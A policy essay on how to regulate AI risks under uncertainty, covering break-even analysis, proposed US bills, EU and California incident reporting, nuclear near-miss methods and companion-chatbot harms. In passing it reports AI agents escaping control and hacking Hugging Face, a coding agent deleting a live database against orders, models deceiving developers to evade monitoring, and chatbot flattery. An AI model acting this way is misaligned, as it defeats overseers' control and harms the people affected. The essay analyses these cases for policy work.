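Suppose a rule costs €100 million and would prevent half of a €10 billion harm. If the danger is real, the rule would save €5 billion. Dividing €100 million by €5 billion gives a break-even probability of 2%, above which the rule is worth its cost. The probability and the cost have to cover the same period, so a yearly cost needs a yearly probability.

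A government that follows this rule will often regulate dangers that turn out not to be real. Suppose it faces 50 separate dangers of this kind, each with a 2% chance of being real, and regulating them all costs €5 billion. On average, one danger turns out to be real, and the rule for it saves €5 billion. The policy breaks even although the other 49 rules were unnecessary. A long list of unnecessary rules therefore doesn't show that the policy was wrong, though the government would find them very hard to defend to the companies that paid for them.

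Often nobody knows whether the probability is 2%, as Narayanan and Kapoor would object, and the size of the harm may be just as uncertain. But the calculation can also be run backwards to show that anyone who opposes the rule because of its cost must think the probability is below 2% or dispute one of the other numbers. The US Department of Homeland Security has used this kind of break-even analysis for counter-terrorism rules because it could not say how often attacks would occur.

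### What changes if the government can wait

The basic rule leaves out the option to decide later, which governments usually have. How much a government loses by waiting depends on whether anyone can repair the damage done in the meantime.

If a lender overcharges its customers, a court can order refunds. Suppose remedies like this could undo 80% of the €10 billion harm at little cost. That leaves €2 billion of harm, of which the rule prevents half, so the break-even probability rises to 10%. If none of the harm can be undone, as with deaths, the probability stays at 2%. Legislators may also judge an irreversible loss to be worse than its money value. If they count it as €30 billion, the break-even probability falls to about 0.7%.

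Waiting can also bring new information. Suppose the government will know for certain in a year whether the danger is real, and that if it is, a tenth of the preventable damage, €500 million, will occur in the meantime. Acting now costs €100 million either way. Waiting costs money only if the danger is real, in which case the government loses €500 million in damage and then pays €100 million for the rule. The expected cost of waiting is €600 million times the probability that the danger is real, so acting now is cheaper only if that probability is above 100/600, or about 17%.

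Collingridge's problem brings the break-even probability back down. If companies have to rebuild products already on sale, the late rule might cost €500 million instead of €100 million. Waiting would then cost €1 billion if the danger is real, and the break-even probability would be 10%.

| Situation | Act now if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| Now or never, and nobody can undo the harm | 2% |
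| Now or never, but repairs can undo 80% of the harm | 10% |
| Certain answer in a year, a tenth of the preventable harm in the meantime | 17% |
| The same, but a late rule costs five times as much | 10% |
| Certain answer in a year, half of the preventable harm in the meantime | 4% |

The figures are invented, but they show that two people can agree on the probability and still disagree about the rule. At a probability of 5%, someone who expects a clear answer soon should wait, while someone who expects much of the damage to happen before then should act. The example also favors waiting because it assumes that waiting will settle the question. The 2026 laboratory trial with novices, for example, could not show whether AI helps people who already have the skills to make a virus. If the government would learn nothing from a year of waiting, there is no case for delay.

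### Rules that produce evidence

The government can act to get the information it lacks. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, since the rule would improve that understanding.

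"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 process duties and policies that governments could adopt without first settling which risks are real. These include registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents, letting outsiders assess risks and protecting whistleblowers. By the paper's count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of the 15 in full and another five in part, while the UK had only one, a government institute that studies AI.

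The break-even rule supports the distinction. Suppose the chance that the danger is real is 1%, too low to justify the €100 million rule. A reporting duty costs €5 million and would show within a year whether the danger is real. If it is, the government could still prevent €4.5 billion of damage for €100 million, a net gain of €4.4 billion. The expected gain is 1% of that, or €44 million. The duty would be worth its cost at any probability above about 0.11%. Even if the reports revealed a real danger only one time in ten, the break-even probability would be about 1.1%, still lower than for the full rule.

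Casper and colleagues are probably too confident when they call the downside of such duties "practically negligible". Somebody has to read the reports and respond to them, as well as write them. With both Vioxx and Silicon Valley Bank, the authorities had useful evidence and were slow to act on it.

Still, the two sides come closest here. In 2024, Bommasani and his co-authors called for a registry, testing and incident reports, although Casper and colleagues complained that these proposals gave regulators no particular role. In July 2025, Bommasani and 19 others, including Narayanan, argued in *Science* that policy should actively produce evidence, for example by requiring more transparency and protecting outside researchers. A month earlier, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had written in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence should include modelling, simulations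 and comparisons with past cases as well as observed harm, so it would be unfair to say that this group wants to wait for deaths before acting.

### Early warnings and reversible rules

More fundamentally, people disagree about how closely the first harms will resemble the worst ones. If small accidents come first and have the same causes as large ones, waiting for them is fairly safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, which would give regulators many such accidents to learn from. Casper and colleagues answer with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew. They argue that a good record made engineers neglect warnings.

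The Challenger case is less clear than they suggest. On several earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals that later failed, and engineers had recorded the damage. Managers treated each safe return as a sign that the seals would hold. A rule that counted near misses could have stopped the flights. Similarly, OpenAI's agents made unauthorised internet connections weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Both cases support learning from early events, provided that somebody treats near misses as warnings.

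A biological attack might come without warning. The first success could kill thousands of people, and failed attempts by criminals would probably stay secret. Evidence about one danger can also be little help in predicting another, even when both have the same source. Thalidomide's nerve damage alerted Frances Kelsey, but it gave no indication that the drug would stop babies' limbs from growing. Waiting for more evidence is therefore much easier to justify for hacking, where attempts are frequent and defenders can study them, than for weapons of mass destruction.

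The other question is whether a government can withdraw a rule that turns out to be wrong. People who want evidence first often assume it can't, while those who want early action tend to assume it can. The record is mixed. Britain narrowed its ban on synthetic cannabinoids in 2019 after the ban had caught ordinary research compounds, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they took effect, but the rule behind the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was very hard to change. Even if a government repeals a bad rule, companies don't recover what they spent, and the public has still gone without the products that companies didn't build because of it.

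### Who has to prove what in Congress

When the evidence is thin, the result often depends on who has to supply it. A drug company has to show that its medicine is safe, so missing evidence keeps the medicine off the market. By contrast, the European Commission's review treated a lack of recorded incidents as a reason to leave systems off the high-risk list.

American lawmakers are now choosing between these positions for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth text, a confidential draft that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers, became public in October.

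| Proposal | Who tests the model | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer lacks government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The model falls short of government standards, or the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government blocks it as dangerous, though there are no binding federal safety standards |
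| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | The government finds a foreseeable, imminent risk of very large harm |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the law on medicines. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, it isn't approved and the developer can't release it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he argued that Congress had already made the mistake of waiting to act on social media.

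Anthropic's draft bill put most of the burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policy it had advocated since June, but promised to revise it after the criticism, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

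The word "imminent" matters more than the dollar figure. A 3% chance of a €10 billion harm would justify the €100 million rule in the earlier example, but few people would call that imminent. Anthropic could reply that blocking a major model costs far more than €100 million. If a block cost €2 billion and prevented half of the harm, the break-even probability would be 40%, so a block needs much better evidence than a reporting duty. A narrow test also makes it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. But the test would rarely cover a danger that is unlikely in any given month and catastrophic when it comes, the kind that most worries supporters of early action.

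The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would require developers to meet safety standards before they use a model internally or release it, and would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, even before anyone has identified a particular dangerous ability. But the sponsors also rely on past events. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies.

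The revised FRONTIER Act, led by Representative Lori Trahan, leaves more to outside verifiers. Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, supported an earlier version that Trahan led with Representative Jay Obernolte. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argued that the technology is hard to measure and that "freezing" perfect rules in place won't work. His argument matches Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct, but flexible verifiers can also be lenient, especially if developers can choose among them.

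The Office of Representative Whitesides has described a narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would only collect evidence. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. The bill is similar to the reporting duty in the calculation above, and people on both sides of the dispute could support it.

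None of the three main bills is law. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, one of them a Republican, released it as a discussion draft on 2 December, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 earlier AI bills had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

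## How can the two approaches be combined?

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, which cover the most advanced AI models, already combine forecasts with incident reports. Both start from feared catastrophes and require developers to report some incidents, but those reports have little influence on the categories. Regulators of nuclear power and illegal drugs have linked the two kinds of evidence more closely, though their methods also have weaknesses.

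### Four named risks and an open search

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for models that pose a systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting call it a "voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

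Every signatory must assess four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

For each of these, the signatory sets measurable capability levels, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when the model will reach the next one.

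Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. They must consider serious incidents and near misses involving their own models and similar ones. The Code also suggests using incident databases, forecasts and surveys of ordinary people. The examples signatories must draw on include public mental health, discrimination and non-consensual intimate images, which company thresholds usually leave out.

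But the next step will probably exclude most of those harms, because a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A developer could find that its chatbot encourages despair and still exclude that risk because much weaker models do the same. The legal compliance document that OpenAI published in May 2026 lists only the four named risks.

### What California asks developers to report

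California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standard for these frameworks. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

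They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. In the EU, the deadlines start on the day a company learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model contributes to a death | Report within 10 days | Report only if the death follows loss of control, tampering with or theft of the model's weights (the values it learned in training), or a catastrophe |
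| A model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach without injuries | Report within 5 days | Usually no report |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring | No separate deadline | Report if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it |
| A near miss | Reassess the company's framework if the event casts serious doubt on it | No separate duty |

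The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of California's rules. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Yet Jonathan Snow, a state emergency-services official, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the Mission Local article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). LawAI, a legal research group, explains that three of the law's four kinds of incident clearly did not apply. It thought the fourth, deception of the developer, might apply, but doubted that it did.

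*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was by then asking the state to strengthen it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". If he is right, the people who wrote the reporting rules could also have foreseen it.

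If EU law covered models still in testing, OpenAI would have had five days to report under the Code, starting on 20 July, when it realised that its models were responsible. The Code also requires more detail than SB 53. Its final report must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, whereas SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, requires only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use.

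### Can the reports change the categories?

Neither the EU nor California appears to have published a count of these reports by early December 2026. California's first yearly summary, with names removed, is due by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must begin a yearly review of which models and developers the law covers. The review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident, and only the legislature can change that definition or the law's coverage.

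A signatory to the EU's Code must reassess its framework every year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that its risks are no longer acceptable. It can then add a risk to its own list. Adding a fifth named risk for all signatories would require a revision of the Code, and incidents do not trigger a revision automatically.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and then checks their claims. The report also says California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This condition is important because the law as written did not cover the best-known AI break-in of the year.

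### Near misses in a model of the accident

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. In March 1979 much the same sequence began at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania with a similar design. That reactor was near full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

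The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that year. Plant operators report faults, and analysts enter each one into a model of the steps that could lead to core damage. They calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already failed. An event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

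Suppose a reactor loses outside power. It has two backup generators, each with a 5% chance of failing, and if both fail, the crew has a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. The probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 4,000. If one generator turns out to have been broken already, the probability was 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 200, even though power was restored and nobody noticed a problem.

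The programme's first study found 169 precursors in reports from 1969 to 1979. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 years of reactor operation. A theoretical study in 1975 had estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 a year, at least 30 times lower. Industry reviewers argued that the new figure was too high, and much of it did come from a few events, including Three Mile Island. Still, the near misses showed that the theoretical estimate needed to be re-examined.

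An AI developer could score events the same way. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in May 2026, an analyst could have asked which remaining barriers kept them out of another company's servers.

She would have had much less to work with than a nuclear engineer. There is no agreed model of how AI accidents unfold, and an event gets no score if it follows a route missing from the model used. If a developer underestimates an AI system, as OpenAI did, that mistake may also weaken several barriers at once, and multiplying separate failure probabilities for them would greatly understate the danger.

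Incident reports also need to show why something happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases lack the most useful evidence, such as an agent's written reasoning and browser history. It recommends that developers keep activity logs, documents about the system and details of the tools the agent used. An investigator could then tell whether the cause lay in the agent's training, in its surroundings (for example, a malicious web page) or in a misunderstanding of the task.

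### How much should two bad cases count?

Near misses and incidents can also update a forecast of how often a harm will occur. Suppose experts expect 0.2 serious events a year, or one every five years, and give that forecast the weight of five years' data. Statisticians can express this as a gamma distribution with parameters 1 and 5, as if the experts had already seen one event in five years. If events occur independently at a steady rate, the new estimate is

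(1 + new events) ÷ (5 + new years)

Two events in one year raise the estimate to 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5 a year, while two years without an event lower it only to 1 ÷ 7, or about 0.14.

Events change the estimate more than quiet years do because they are more surprising. Under the experts' forecast, the probability of two years without an event was about 71%, and the probability of two or more events in one year was less than 3%.

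The result depends heavily on the weight of the forecast, even if everyone begins with 0.2.

| Weight of the forecast | After two events in one year | After two quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year of data | 1.40 a year | 0.04 a year |
| 5 years | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 50 years | 0.24 | 0.19 |

If the law requires action at 0.4 events a year, the two events are enough to require it in the first two rows but not in the last. People who argue about whether a danger is "speculative" are often disagreeing about how much observation time a forecast should count for. Someone who thinks catastrophe forecasts are guesswork should count one as a few months of observation, and accept that two real cases will then greatly change the estimate. If they instead trust a detailed threat model, they should count it as many years, but still lower their estimate somewhat after a decade without incidents.

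The weights given to past incidents and to expected capabilities have to be written down before cases come up. Otherwise, each side will choose the weights that give the answer it wants, as banks could under Basel's operational-risk method.

It is unrealistic to assume a steady rate for AI, because the models and the number of users change every few months. An analyst can account for this by giving old evidence less weight. If she halves that weight when a new generation of models arrives, the same two events raise the estimate to 0.71 instead of 0.5. With the Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues propose, she could reduce the weight separately for each factor.

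### From one incident to a test for the whole class

A regulator can also use a single incident to find a cause of harm and then test every similar product for it. Medicines regulators did this after the drug terfenadine was found to disturb heart rhythms. This method requires only one well-understood case.

In July 2025 a coding agent on the programming service Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. A tester could give other agents a dummy database, tell them not to change it and see which ones obey, without waiting for another company to lose its data.

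*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses real events to look for gaps in existing tests. The registry holds 487 records of failures and security flaws, and it separates harm that somebody suffered from harm that researchers only showed to be possible. In 92 records, an agent went wrong without any attacker. InjecAgent, a widely used security test, has 1,054 cases, all triggered by an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a database when nobody is attacking it.

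The registry can't show how often agents fail. Real harm occurred in 179 of its 202 records of attacks and accidental failures, but in only five of its 285 records from researchers' demonstrations and disclosures. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of harmful cases would fall even if agents were no safer.

Generalising from an incident can also go wrong if investigators identify the wrong cause. When ChatGPT became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes, which had each looked helpful on their own, "may have played a part" when combined. Even a test based on the right cause may reject useful products, and developers may train models to pass it without fixing the fault.

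### Listings that expire

Britain can ban a new drug for up to 12 months while its scientific advisers study it. Ministers first used this power in April 2012 against methoxetamine, which dealers sold as a legal alternative to ketamine. The advisers concluded that it was harmful, and a permanent ban followed in February 2013.

A provisional listing for AI could work the same way. The regulator would act on limited evidence, impose duties that are fairly cheap to meet, and set a date when the listing would lapse unless the evidence supported it. The AI Act has no such option. The Commission can remove a use from Annex III, but listings have no expiry date.

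Temporary rules can become permanent through habit. Congress repeatedly extended the temporary US ban on fentanyl-related substances before making it permanent. An effective provisional duty could also lapse by mistake, because it would prevent incidents and its opponents would then cite the low number of incidents as a reason to end it.

The regulator can reduce both problems by stating at the start what evidence she requires. For instance, she might let the listing lapse if companies show that harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 sessions. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes about 300,000 checked sessions without any cases of harm. She should also extend the listing for any company that fails to supply its data, since otherwise companies would benefit from not checking for harm.

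### A standing search outside the categories

Each of these methods works on harms that somebody has already categorized or noticed in an incident. In a standing search for other harms, staff regularly read the complaints and incidents that fit no category, group those that might share a cause, and ask testers to investigate the most worrying groups. Open-ended testing similarly looks for abilities that nobody has yet identified. This kind of testing led Anthropic and OpenAI to the weaknesses in cryptography.

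The search has no natural end, and it will produce many false leads. Suppose analysts check 1,000 combinations of products and harms, and in none of them does the product cause the harm. If their test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, they will get about 50 false alarms. Repeating the test on fresh data should leave only two or three, but collecting that data takes time, and victims of real harms would also have to wait for the results.

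The Code gives the job of searching to developers, who may lose money if they find something. A public body has less to lose, but it sees less of what users and models do.

### A combined procedure

A regulator could join these methods in seven steps:

1. Publish each feared harm with the steps that could lead to it, an estimated yearly rate and the weight of that estimate.
2. Collect serious incidents, near misses and complaints, and keep a separate file for cases that fit no category.
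3. Record which safeguards failed in each case, which ones held and whether other products share the cause.
4. List a use for 18 months, with cheap duties, after one credible serious case or two independent near misses that fit the same plausible route to harm.
5. Turn the cause into a test, and require every company with such a product to run it and to count its users and known harms.
6. Impose expensive duties only if the updated estimate passes a level published in step 1.
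7. Let the listing lapse after 18 months unless the evidence named at the start supports it.

The separation between steps 4 and 6 matters most, because one death is plenty of evidence to justify a test and a reporting duty but too little to justify an expensive rule.

### Companion chatbots from January 2023

Suppose a regulator had started this procedure at the beginning of 2023. She expects 0.2 deaths a year linked to companion chatbots, gives that estimate the same weight as five years of data, and sets the threshold for expensive duties at 0.4 deaths a year. Anyone who picks these numbers in 2026 already knows what happened, so the exercise can expose obvious faults in the procedure but can't prove that it works.

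| Date | What became known | What the regulator would have done |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | She has the 2020 test in which a chatbot approved of suicide and the 2022 forecast of unsafe reliance. Replika users complain of unwanted sexual messages. | Open a file and ask companies for complaints |
| February 2023 | Italy acts against Replika. The company removes erotic role-play, and some users are distraught. | Record a near miss for emotional dependence |
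| Late March 2023 | A newspaper reports the Belgian man's death. Journalists find that the app will discuss suicide methods. | List companion chatbots by the end of April |
| July 2023 | A British court hears that a Replika chatbot had encouraged a man who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. | Add violence towards others to the test |
| October 2023 | No new case | Begin the cheap duties, six months after listing |
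| October 2024 | Sewell Setzer's mother sues over his death that February. | Renew the listing and consider expensive duties |

The procedure would have been too late for the Belgian man. But the lighter duties, such as testing how a chatbot responds to suicidal users and referring those users to crisis services, would have begun about two years before New York's law and four months before Setzer died, though nobody can know whether they would have saved him.

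The expensive duties, such as strict age checks, would have taken longer. With one known death by the end of 2023, the estimate was 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. It passed 0.4 only after the October 2024 lawsuit, when two deaths in about 1.8 years gave 3 ÷ 6.8, or 0.44. A regulator who had given her forecast the weight of half a year would have reached 0.73 at the end of 2023 and imposed the duties then.

The wording of the feared harm also affects the listing date. If step 1 had named "harm to emotionally fragile users" rather than suicide, the 2020 test and the distress of Replika's users might have counted as two near misses on the same route. The listing would then have come in February 2023, before anyone had reported a death.

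### What it might have flagged wrongly

The same broad wording would have covered more products that did no serious harm. Several users published threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, so search assistants that threaten users would have qualified for their own listing under step 4. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and no serious injury came to light. The listing would probably have lapsed in 2024, after every company with a search assistant had paid for tests.

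Some companion apps may also do good. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and reported in January 2024 that 30 of them had said, without being asked, that it stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have been safe anyway. But these reports would have been a good reason to avoid a ban, as would users' distress in February 2023, when Replika abruptly changed how its chatbots behaved.

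Even duties that are easy to meet would often have been triggered by mistake. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in danger, and a filter detects 90% of them but also flags 2% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag almost 20,000. That is acceptable if the app responds by showing a helpline number, but hardly if it locks the account or calls the police.

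The listing could also have been too narrow. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and a category limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered ChatGPT. The regulator would have had to define the category by what people do, such as holding long emotional conversations, and then check whether people had begun using general assistants this way.

### What no combination fixes

All these methods depend on somebody noticing an incident and reporting it. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Her parents sued in September 2025. If the regulator had known of the case at the end of 2023, the regulator's estimate would have been 0.5 instead of 0.33, high enough to trigger expensive duties almost ten months sooner.

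Penalties can deter companies from hiding incidents, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. KQED notes that Hugging Face had already shut down the July 2026 intrusion on its own before the EU's five-day deadline would have started for OpenAI.

Some harms may occur without any earlier case. If the first AI-assisted biological attack came after ten years without an incident, the updating formula would have lowered the estimate from 0.2 to about 0.07 by the day before the attack. Near misses might have kept the estimate higher, but only if they had been discovered. For dangers like this, the regulator has to rely on the threat model and on safeguards that don't lapse just because no incident has occurred.

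People can also ignore a signal that reaches them. After the valve stuck at Davis-Besse, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that had designed the reactor, worked out what could happen if operators cut the cooling at higher power. In February 1978 he urged colleagues to send plants new instructions. Other managers raised questions, and the memos went unanswered for months. The company still hadn't sent new instructions when Three Mile Island's operators made the same mistake 13 months later.

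Requiring a public reply by a deadline makes this kind of neglect harder. The US Department of Transportation, for example, must answer safety recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days. It may refuse a recommendation, but it must explain why.
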